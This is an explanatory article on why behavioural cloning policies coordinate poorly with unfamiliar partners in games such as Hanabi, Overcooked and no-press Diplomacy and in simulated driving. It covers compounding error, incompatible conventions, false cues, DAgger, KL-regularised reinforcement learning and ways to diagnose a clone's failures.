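# Why behavioural cloning policies coordinate poorly with unseen partners, and how regularised reinforcement learning addresses the gap

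## Cloned policies, unseen partners and the games used to test them

Behavioural cloning trains an artificial agent to predict what people did in recorded situations and then act on its predictions. Researchers use it to build agents that must work alongside people, hoping that an agent that copies people will also learn how they cooperate. This can fail in Hanabi, a card game in which players must work as a team. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cloned human play from a collection of about 100,000 two-player games. Their clones predicted about two in three human moves, yet scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games with copies of themselves. Versions for three players scored zero in most of their games.

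One remedy is regularised reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn reward in the game but penalises it for acting differently from the cloned policy.

### Policies, clones and rewards

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to an agent, given what the agent has observed. In Hanabi, the observation is what one player has seen of the game so far. A policy might assign 70 per cent to playing the leftmost card, 20 per cent to discarding it and 10 per cent to all other actions combined. People also have policies in this sense, although nobody can write them down.

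Behavioural cloning fits a policy to human records by supervised learning, using each recorded situation as an input and the action the human took as the correct output. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, this is ordinary classification with the standard cross-entropy loss, as Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The loss for one move is −ln p, where p is the probability that the clone gave to the human's action. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all recorded moves.

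The training loss covers only the situations in the records. Training has therefore done little or nothing to correct the clone's guesses in off-distribution situations, which are rare or absent in the data. The loss also does not depend on the consequences of an error, so it can penalise a wrong prediction that would lose the game exactly as much as a harmless one.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a reward, a number that the environment returns during play, such as a point for each card played correctly. The algorithm runs the policy, records the reward and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. It needs no human examples, but in a game for several players something must control the other players. The usual solution is self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the players. Researchers also use "self-play" for a test in which a finished policy plays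 with copies of itself. In cross-play, they put separately trained policies on the same team.

If the partner's policy stays fixed, its moves become part of the environment, and reinforcement learning can search for a best response, the policy that earns the most reward with that partner. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes finding a best response to a clone as the standard way to build an agent for human partners. This would be ideal if the clone were a perfect model of people.

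### Which side of the road

Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road. Each driver earns 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can gain by switching sides alone. But if a driver from a country that keeps left meets one from a country that keeps right, and each drives as they do at home, they will crash.

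A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners share it. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating a convention as one of the possible equilibria of a coordination game. They call two conventions incompatible if combining one player's part from the first with the other players' parts from the second does not give an equilibrium.

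They also ran the road example as an experiment. Ten agents moved about a grid, each seeing only its own surroundings. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across twenty separate training runs in self-play, the agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. When the researchers moved an agent from one run into a group of nine from another, it scored well if the group shared its convention and poorly if not. The reward did not favour either side, so chance events early in training presumably determined which convention the agents learned.

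More realistic simulators leave even more room for this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

### Measuring the distance from human play

Regularised reinforcement learning needs a number for how far an agent has moved from its anchor policy, the frozen clone that represents human play. A penalty weight, written λ, then sets how much that distance costs. Most of the work in this field measures the distance by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions over the same actions. For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the first probability and the second. Then average these logarithms, weighting each action by its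 probability under the first distribution:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The result is zero if the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

If a clone keeps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and a new policy picks each side with probability 0.5, the KL divergence between them depends on which policy comes first. With the clone first, it is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. With the new policy first, it is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

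The order can matter much more than that. If the new policy always keeps right, the divergence is 0.11 with the new policy first but infinite with the clone first, because the new policy gives zero probability to something the clone sometimes does. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, put the clone first, whereas Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, put the agent's policy first.

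### Two meanings of "unseen partner"

An unseen partner is a teammate, human or artificial, with whom the agent did not train. Two research problems use the idea differently.

Zero-shot coordination is coordination between agents from separate training runs of the same method. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which learning method designers should all adopt if they build agents independently and cannot consult each other about the details. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine. Their proposed method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose labels for interchangeable things have been randomly shuffled. It chooses the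 0.9 lever because that is the only one that differs from the rest.

That answer is right if the partner reasons the same way, but it gets no reward with a partner who always pulls the first lever out of habit.

Ad-hoc teamwork allows for such a partner. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define it as cooperation without joint training or signals agreed beforehand. The agent cannot change how its teammates play, and all of them share a goal, although some may also have their own aims. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as a special case in which every player receives the same reward. Dizdarević and colleagues instead distinguish the two by training method, which is the distinction that matters for work with people, because a human partner does not come from a training run. Good cross-play between runs of one method is therefore weak evidence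 of good play with humans, even though other-play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents in a preliminary trial.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test with a human proxy, which is an artificial agent or a recording that stands in for people. Many results in this field come from proxies, and a proxy built from a clone can share the clone's faults.

### The four test settings

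**Hanabi.** Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card restores one. The team loses one of its three shared lives when someone plays a card that does not fit. Losing the third life ends the game, and under the strict scoring that Dizdarević and colleagues use, the team then scores zero however many cards it has placed.

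Hints are scarce, so experienced players read more into them than their literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this effect in *The Convention Gap*. For every card played in 425 games on the website hanab.live, they calculated the chance of failure given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Human pairs failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference.

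One convention from that system, the finesse, uses a hint about one card to tell the partner to play a different card. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked at plays that fit this pattern, in which, after a colour hint about one card, a player immediately played another card that no hint had touched. If the hints were read literally, such plays should fail 70 per cent of the time, but they failed less than 6 per cent of the time. Machines also develop their own codes. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a newcomer would have no way of guessing.

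Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game **Overcooked**, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both then receive a reward of 20. Each cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The score is usually the total reward over 400 time steps. The researchers used five kitchen layouts, some so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way. In one layout, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone.

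**Diplomacy without messages.** In no-press Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit may hold its position, move, carry another unit across water or support another unit, including a rival's. Only one player can win, but winning is almost impossible without help from others. Players cannot talk, so they can signal only through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a behavioural cloning policy on more than 150,000 human games.

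Bakhtin and colleagues mostly score a drawn game by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would receive 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The average over seven players is always about 14 per cent, which is the baseline for an agent's score.

**Simulated driving.** The driving studies use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The simulator places each vehicle at its recorded starting point and gives it a destination from the recording. Cornelisse and Vinitsky give an agent a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Cornelisse and colleagues also subtract 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Neither reward includes a term for lanes, courtesy or a safe distance.

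In the self-play test, one policy drives every vehicle. In the other main test, called log-replay or human-replay in the two papers, the policy drives one vehicle while the rest follow paths recorded from human drivers. The replayed cars cannot brake or give way in response to the agent, and one may run into it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore report collisions that the agent caused separately from all collisions. The test can show whether an agent fits in with what human drivers did, but not how they would have responded to it.

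### Human conventions without competence, and the reverse

Behavioural cloning preserves human conventions better than human skill, though it preserves even the conventions only in part. Clones often play worse than the average person they copy, according to Hu and colleagues. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on only 1,700 human Hanabi games. It kept the common practice of treating a fresh colour hint as a signal to play the card, but it lost the rarer finesse-like plays and scored zero in every game with a copy of itself. When they cloned an artificial player instead, the copy became steadily more faithful as they raised the number of games from 1,858 to 20,000, so a larger set of human games might well preserve some of the rarer conventions.

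Training on reward alone makes agents competent but does not teach them human conventions, and more computing power does not change that. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a complex cooperative game may allow any number of conventions, of which people use only a few. In their clearest example, agents that learned to talk to each other purely through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

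The traffic experiment suggests how cloning and reinforcement learning might be combined. Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the training with 20 observed moves, two from each of the ten drivers in the group that the new agent would join. This was far too little data to produce a competent driver by cloning, but when added to reinforcement learning, it was enough for the agent to learn to drive on the group's side of the road.

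## How cloning goes wrong when other players are in the game

The situations a clone faces during play depend on what it and its partner have already done, so a clone that scores well on human records may still play poorly once the game reaches situations unlike those in the records. Some of these failures would also affect an agent playing alone. Others occur only because there is another player, and collecting more of the same data does not fix them.

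### Errors that compound

One mistake by a clone often leads to another. Suppose a cloned driver drifts too close to the kerb. Human drivers rarely do this, so the recordings hold few examples of steering back, and the clone's next action is little better than a guess. If the guess is bad, the car ends up in a position that the recordings cover even less.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a clone that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. If J is the expected total cost, then

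J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The clone can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. After that it may not recover for the rest of the task, and could incur a loss of up to 1 on each of at most T remaining steps. Multiplying T, ε and T gives the bound, εT².

Some tasks are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, it errs 1 per cent of the time. When it has to work from its own output, a wrong item makes the following ones wrong too, until a second error happens to cancel the first. The paper's formula then gives about 15 mistakes in 65 steps and about 42 in 130. If errors did not carry over, 65 steps would give 0.65.

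Even a small error rate per move adds up over a game of 65 moves. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of taking play outside the situations that the data cover, 52 per cent of games (0.99^65) stay within those situations throughout. At 2 per cent per move, only 27 per cent do. If a human partner makes half the moves and never takes play outside the data, the figure for the 1 per cent clone rises to 72 per cent.

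The damage comes from moves that hardly anyone would make, so these percentages differ from the share of human moves that a clone fails to predict. The Hanabi clones of Dizdarević and colleagues missed about one human move in three, but many of the moves they chose instead were presumably ones that another person would have made.

Later theory gives more favourable results. The older analysis counts wrong moves as the loss, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the logarithmic loss that most people use in practice, and compared whole games by the clone with whole games by the expert. In their best case, the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, and one network handles every step and can represent the expert's policy. The number of recordings needed then grows only in proportion to the length of the game, or not at all if the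 total reward has a fixed range. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their clones fell no further behind the expert as episodes grew longer.

Human data probably belong to a harder case. Foster and colleagues prove that when an expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. People's choices vary, and records pooled from thousands of players vary more. The analysis also assumes that the clone will act in the environment where the expert was recorded, which in a multiplayer game includes the partners.

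### A partner who plays differently

A new partner can put a clone in unfamiliar situations even if the clone makes no mistakes. Suppose that in every recorded game of Overcooked, the left-hand cook brings the onions and the right-hand cook brings the dishes. A clone of the left-hand cook copies this perfectly, then meets a partner who also brings onions. The pot fills up, each cook is left holding a spare onion, and no recording shows what a person would do next.

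Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that this gap can remain no matter how much data there is. They study a mediator, such as a route-planning app, that recommends an action to each of several agents, who may ignore the advice if something else suits them better. The "value gap" is how much worse off an agent is with the learned mediator than with the expert one when everybody obeys. The "regret gap" is how much more an agent could gain by disobeying the learned mediator than by disobeying the expert.

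In one constructed game, everyone who follows the expert's advice takes the lower of two routes, so every recording shows that route. A learner can match the expert exactly there and have a value gap of zero. But if one agent changes its first action, play moves to a situation that no recording contains. The expert would still recommend something sensible, but the learner could recommend anything, so the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game. Even infinitely many recordings would not help, because they would all follow the lower route.

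The regret gap is not quite the right measure of teamwork in Hanabi, because partners do not deviate for private gain. But whatever their motive, partners can still lead the game into situations the demonstrations don't cover. A beginner or an expert from a different community can do this, just as a selfish driver can by taking the upper route.

In the example of Tang and colleagues, a learner that knew where each action led could steer back to familiar situations, but knowing the rules of the game does not always make up for missing data. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For any method that learns only from a fixed set of recordings, they construct a game in which the learned policies stay far from equilibrium, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of the rules. The simplest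 kind of clone illustrates the difficulty, because it copies the observed action frequencies in situations it has records of and picks an action at random in all others.

Most real gaps are only partial, because the data contain a few examples. Freihaut and colleagues bound the damage by multiplying the cloning error by a coefficient that compares how often a situation arises once a player deviates with how often it arises in the recordings. Suppose a situation occurs in one recorded game in a thousand, but a new partner causes it in every second game. Errors in that situation then matter 500 times as much in play as they did in training. A collection of 100,000 games would hold about 100 examples, and a collection of 1,700 would hold one or two.

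Cloning is safe under some conditions. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that a clone inherits the experts' equilibrium if the experts visit every situation and the clone matches them exactly. Small errors also do limited harm if each expert has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. Conventions don't meet this second condition, because the best side of the road to drive on depends on which side everyone else uses.

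According to Freihaut and colleagues, cloning should work with partners who look for the best reply to the clone, if each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. Keeping left meets this condition, since it is the only best response to a driver who keeps left. But the guarantee does not cover a driver who keeps right out of habit, because that driver is not looking for the best reply.

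A clone can also coordinate badly even when its games reach much the same situations as human games. Bergerault and colleagues describe a cooperative game with three situations, in which the expert pair earns an average of two-thirds of a point per step. Another pair visits each situation exactly as often as the experts but loses a point on every step, because its members choose actions that do not fit together.

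### Half the pairs pass on the left

Suppose we record many pairs of people walking towards each other in a corridor. In half of the pairs, both people keep to their own left, and in the other half both keep to their own right, so no pair collides.

The best possible clone gives each side a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69 per choice, and no network can lower that, because nothing in the scene indicates which side a given pair will use. If two copies of the clone meet in the corridor and choose independently, both go left a quarter of the time, both go right a quarter of the time, and they collide the other half. With a 90:10 split in the data, they would still collide in 18 per cent of meetings. Each clone models one person perfectly, but they collide because their choices aren't coordinated the way the recorded pairs' choices were.

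Having the clone always take its most probable action is an easy but partial fix. If 90% of people keep left and 10% keep right, copies of the clone would never collide with each other, but they would still collide with people who keep right. A self-play test would not reveal this problem.

When the action is a steering angle or a path, the clone may go straight ahead instead of choosing a side, because a model that outputs one path tends towards the average of the left and right paths in its data. In *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), two simulated agents had to swap places around a central obstacle. An ordinary clone, trained on demonstrations divided evenly among six ways of doing this, hit the obstacle in 98 of 100 trials.

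The next experiment used diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path. Because the noise differs each time, the model can reproduce several distinct ways of passing without blending them. With diffusion alone, the agents hit the obstacle once in 100 trials, but they hit each other in 52 because neither could observe the other. When each agent could see the other's position and replan along the way, 15 trials ended in a collision of any kind. Diffusion therefore stopped the blending, and most of the remaining improvement came from responding to the partner.

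Dong and colleagues also had two real robot arms carry a basket around an obstacle, after training on 16 demonstrations. The arms succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, although they sometimes set off in opposite directions before settling on a side. In highly symmetric settings the method can still produce incompatible choices or a standstill, and the researchers leave human partners to future work. The task is also forgiving because an arm's first few centimetres of movement show where it is heading while there is still time to change, whereas a Hanabi player cannot give part of a hint and then withdraw it.

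Remembering earlier moves can serve the same purpose as watching the partner's first steps. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or decline and score 0. Either way, he then learns the number. Each pair of agents that trains together develops its own code, so a Bob who meets a new Alice would lose half a point per round on average by guessing blindly. If he declines at first and remembers the answers, he can work out her code one letter at a time, inferring the fourth letter once he knows the other three.

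Memory works here because Alice sticks to one code and reveals it early, and Bob loses nothing while he learns it. It cannot help strangers who meet only once in a corridor. If they meet repeatedly, a clone with memory can learn from the recorded pairs to keep to the side it used last time, which works if the first meeting went well. If the first meeting ended in a collision, the clone has no human example to follow, because no recorded pair ever collided.

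A policy may not use its memory even when doing so would help. Ni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single Bob with a pool of different Alices. As the pool grew, Bob had more trouble adapting to each Alice and settled on the same compromise strategy with all of them.

### False cues

Giving a clone a memory can also make it worse. Consider an Overcooked player who stands still for the 20 steps that the soup takes to cook, then moves off to serve it. A rule that repeats the previous action gets 19 of these 21 actions right, missing only the first wait and the move to serve. In play, an agent that followed this rule would keep waiting and never serve the soup.

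de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem with the example of a light on a car's dashboard that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking. A clone that can see the dashboard may therefore learn to brake only when the light is on, and so never start. A clone with the same network but no view of the dashboard has to look at the road.

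They added the expert's previous action to the clone's inputs in two control tasks and several Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Clones with and without this input predicted unseen expert moves almost perfectly, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the clones with it had a lower prediction loss than the others but played worse.

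de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results from simulated driving. A clone that received the car's past positions was better at predicting held-out driving than one that did not. On the road it covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions to the other's 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

A partner's habits can be false cues too. Perhaps the cooks in the recordings always stepped back from the pot after adding the last onion, and their teammates then fetched a dish. A clone could learn to respond to the step back and ignore the contents of the pot. With a partner who stays put, it would not fetch a dish, and the soup would be left in the pot.

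In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis of causal confusion. They argue that the clone in these experiments can observe everything relevant, so with enough varied data and an adequate model, it would learn to weight each cue properly. They attribute the failure to compounding error, made worse because the clone's own actions control one of its inputs. For example, a clone that brakes once by mistake sees that it has just braked and brakes again. On either account, a clone can have a low loss on held-out human data and still have this problem.

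These papers suggest different remedies. De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then look for the subset that produces good behaviour. They either ask an expert about the situations where the resulting policies differ most or run the candidates and compare their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which inputs to hide by varying the system's starting state, without consulting an expert. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the habit of repeating the previous action, but it needs nothing beyond the recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) also uses records of where people were looking to steer the clone towards the features that mattered to them.

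### Moves without the planning behind them

Records of play contain the moves people chose but not the thinking behind them. A chess player may spend minutes comparing lines of play before moving, but a clone has to get from the position to a move in a single pass through its network.

The effect depends on how good the cloned players were. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess clones that each learned from about 10 million online games by players of similar strength. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the available score. The clone of players rated around 1100 appears to be stronger than the people it copies, but the clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of points weaker than them. In Go, clones trained on master games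 have not got beyond the middle of the expert range.

Averaging probably explains the strength of the weaker clone. Suppose ten weak players face the same position, six find the right move, and the other four make four different mistakes. A clone that always takes the most probable move will play the right one every time, while a clone that picks moves at random in proportion to its predictions will err as often as the players do. Averaging doesn't help when the right move depends on a detail that distinguishes the position from hundreds of similar ones, and strong players gain much of their advantage in such positions.

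Bullet chess is an exception that supports this explanation. The 1900 clone keeps up with the players it imitates in bullet games, where they have so little time that they must rely on intuition. When they have more time to think, they play better than the clone. In a cooperative game, some of that thinking is about how a partner will interpret a move, so a clone that lacks it may coordinate worse as well as play less skilfully. Jacob and colleagues found that adding search during play restores much of the lost strength.

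### What more data can repair

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by what it takes to solve them. If the model can represent the expert's policy, more data is enough. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time were of this kind, so a clone's success on them is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

The problem is harder if the model cannot represent the expert's behaviour, but a simulator may be enough if the expert has at least occasionally visited every situation the clone will reach. Researchers can run the clone in the simulator to see which situations come up, then give the matching human records more weight in training. If the clone reaches situations the expert never visited, someone has to ask the expert what to do. Even a model that could represent the expert perfectly may need this help, because an unfamiliar partner can lead it into situations where no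 record shows what the expert would have done.

| Failure | More recordings of the same kind | A richer model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Makes the first mistake rarer | Helps if the old model could not represent human play | Teaches recovery, where recovery is possible |
| Unfamiliar partner | No help if the recorded players never reach the new situations | No help | Necessary, unless the recordings include more varied partners |
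| Mixed conventions | No help | Stops the blending of conventions, but does not make partners agree | Necessary: the agent must observe its partner and respond |
| False cues | Help if some recordings break the link between cue and action | No reliable help, and extra inputs can do harm | Expert answers or trial runs can expose the cue |
| Missing planning | Little sign of help in chess | May help in part | Labels add little; calculation during play helps |

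### DAgger and the price of asking people

The standard way to ask the expert is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone play, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the clone on everything, and return to step 2.

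In early rounds, the researchers can let the expert make some of the moves, so that a poor clone does not spend time in situations a better one would never reach. At the end, they keep the version that does best in validation.

DAgger trains the clone on situations that its own mistakes lead to. If the final policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, and a single wrong move adds at most u to the loss when the expert plays on from there, the total extra loss over T moves is at most uTε. With 65 moves, an error rate of 1 per cent and a u of 2, this bound is 1.3, compared with 42 for ordinary cloning. The advantage disappears if mistakes are irreversible, as when a Hanabi team loses its third life, because u can then be as large as T.

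DAgger may be less necessary than it once seemed if the only problem is compounding error. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, asking the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss. The better reason to ask the expert is that a new partner creates situations that the recordings lack.

Unfortunately, this is also where the learner has to ask the expert the most questions. Tang and colleagues extended DAgger to several agents with BLADES, which requires expert advice under every possible deviation by every agent. With only 20 situations and two actions in each, one partner has more than a million possible policies. Freihaut and colleagues' two algorithms avoid this exponential growth, but to halve the distance from equilibrium, one still needs 16 times as many expert answers and the other 256 times as many. Ordinary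 cloning, in the games where it works, needs four times as many recordings for the same improvement.

Labels can be a bottleneck even when the expert is a computer program. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) studies clones that steer many robots through a shared space, with a route-planning program as the expert. Plain DAgger brought no improvement. The method that worked runs a fast, rough planner on samples from the clone's games, finds the point where the clone did the most damage, and calls the slow, accurate planner only there. With this method, a model with 2 million parameters matched an earlier one with 85 million. For human conventions, there is no equivalent of the fast planner to show which situations deserve an expert's time.

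People are also hard to use as experts, because they have to say what they would do, moment by moment, while something else is in control. Spencer and colleagues consider this too demanding to be practical in many settings. De Haan and colleagues note that nobody can put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained clone gets into.

If the partners are people too, each round needs both somebody to play with the clone and somebody to label its moves. If the clone makes half the moves in 1,000 games of 65 moves each, labelling its 32,500 moves at ten seconds per answer takes about 90 hours, on top of the partners' playing time. Retraining then changes how the clone behaves and how the partners respond to it, and the next round begins. The labellers must also share a convention with the partners and with each other, or their answers will bring the corridor problem back into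 the data.

Researchers can avoid the labels by training the agent on reward in a simulator, but the simulated partner is usually another clone with its own gaps.

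## How to tell what is wrong with a clone

A clone that uses the wrong conventions needs a different repair from one that uses the right conventions but sometimes makes a mistake that loses the game. Both can have the same average score, but you can usually tell them apart with a few simple measurements.

### A sequence of tests

1. Find out which human games the records contain, what they scored on average and whether anyone removed the lost ones.
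2. Measure how often the clone's most probable move matches the human's move in games kept out of training.
3. Let copies of the clone play together. Record the mean score, the median, the share of games that end in total failure and the mean of the other games.
4. Put the clone on a team with a stronger partner who keeps the same conventions, and record the same four numbers. As a control, give that partner a teammate who uses different conventions.
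5. If the cause is still unclear, look at particular situations or conventions one at a time.

Steps 3 and 4 need thousands of games, because the rate of rare, complete failures is hard to estimate from a small sample. If one clone fails completely in 11 per cent of games and another in 18 per cent, chance could easily hide the difference in 100 games of each. With 5,000 games of each, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

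Poor accuracy on held-out games suggests that the clone was trained on too few games, that its network is unsuitable, or that its inputs leave out something the players could see. If the clone is accurate but plays poorly with copies of itself, it probably makes mistakes in situations that the training games don't cover, or the copies make incompatible choices.

A clone that does much better with a stronger partner must share many of that partner's conventions, so it probably fails mainly in unfamiliar situations. If it still does badly with a stronger partner, it may follow different conventions or make more errors than any partner could compensate for. If it does well in self-play but poorly in cross-play, this suggests that it has settled on one of several conventions in the data, like the clone in the corridor that always keeps right.

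Comparing the median score with the mean shows whether the mean describes a typical game. When the median is far above the mean, most games go well and a minority fail badly. When both are mediocre and total failures are rare, the clone plays every game rather weakly, perhaps because it lacks the planning behind the human moves.

### The Hanabi clones with copies of themselves

Dizdarević and colleagues trained two clones on 101,096 two-player games and another two on 46,525 three-player games. They tested each clone in 5,000 games of self-play after each pass through the data and kept the version with the highest average score. The clones always took their most probable move. Dividing a clone's average score by the share of games it survived gives its average score in those games.

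| | Two-player clone 1 | Two-player clone 2 | Three-player clone 1 | Three-player clone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score in the data | 23.1 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Average in self-play | 19.6 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Games that scored zero | 11% | 18% | 76% | 66% |
| Average of the other games | 22.1 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Perfect games | 16% | 20% | 1% | 2% |

When the clones survive, they play almost as well as the people they copied. Their three-player scores averaged 5 and 7, but hardly any game scored close to those averages, since most scored zero and the rest scored about 21.

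The two-player clones show why one average is not enough. Clone 2 is the more skilful player, with more perfect games and a higher score when it survives, but its mean is lower because it is more likely to lose all its points.

The records contain no game in which a team lost all its lives, as the lowest human scores are 1 and 2. So it is fairer to compare the human average with the clones' surviving games than with all their games. Fukushima and Puphal found that lost games are also missing from the data that Dizdarević and colleagues released publicly, where the average score is about 23.4. The 425 games in which Fukushima and Puphal measured the finesse came from the same website, were not selected by score, and average only 18.5. The two-player clones may therefore be no worse than the site's ordinary players. Without the lost games, the clones also had fewer examples of what people do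 when a game is going badly.

On held-out games, the clones matched 67 per cent of human moves with two players and 51 per cent with three. Part of this difference arises because a player with two teammates to hint to has 30 possible moves instead of 20. A reader could not predict from either figure that one pair of clones would lose about one game in seven and the other about five in seven.

### The same clone beside stronger partners

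In another self-play run, three-player clone 2 averaged 7.19. Its team averaged 18.92 when its two partners were copies of a stronger agent, which the researchers had trained from this clone by regularised reinforcement learning.

If the clone had been using the wrong conventions, it and its partners would have misread each other's hints. A control agent supports this. It started from the same clone and had the same further training, but without the penalty for deviating from human play. It averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and only 6.93 with the same two partners, so good partners do not make up for every weak teammate.

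Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that the clones have learned human strategies but are brittle in unfamiliar situations. If so, stronger partners help by keeping the team out of situations from which a clone cannot recover. The median scores are consistent with this explanation. When two clones played with one stronger partner, the median was at least 17 in every combination, although the mean was much lower because many games still scored zero.

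Caution is needed because the partners descend from the clone and may have kept some of its quirks along with the human conventions. Teaming the clone with two experienced people would be a cleaner test, but the researchers leave games with people to future work.

The clone also makes only a third of the moves when it has two stronger partners, and this alone could account for most of the improvement. Suppose each clone misplays cards at random and at a constant rate, regardless of what happened earlier. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, a team of three clones that averages 3.4 misplays per game would lose all its lives in 66 per cent of games. Replacing two of the clones with partners who never misplay would lower the average to 1.1 misplays, and the team would lose only 11 per cent of games. If it averaged 21.5 points in the games it survived,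 its overall average would be 19.2, close to the observed 18.92.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the clone's conventions are intact, but weaker evidence that its errors compound. Two further tests would help. One is to measure how soon a second misplay follows the first, since misplays should become more likely after the first if errors compound. The other is to let copies of the clone take over recorded human games halfway through, then compare the results with games the copies played from the start that had the same score and lives at that point. If the copies do better from the human positions, their own earlier play has been leading them into positions they handle worse.

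### Why accuracy is a poor guide to teamwork

No clone could get close to 100 per cent accuracy, because people choose differently in the same position, so 67 per cent is not as poor as it may sound. The best predictor of human chess moves in Monroe, Eilender and colleagues' *Chessformer* (2026) matches 57.1 per cent of them. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even the same amateur does not always repeat a move when a position recurs. Accuracy also depends on which positions are tested. The chess test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions reached once a player is short of time.

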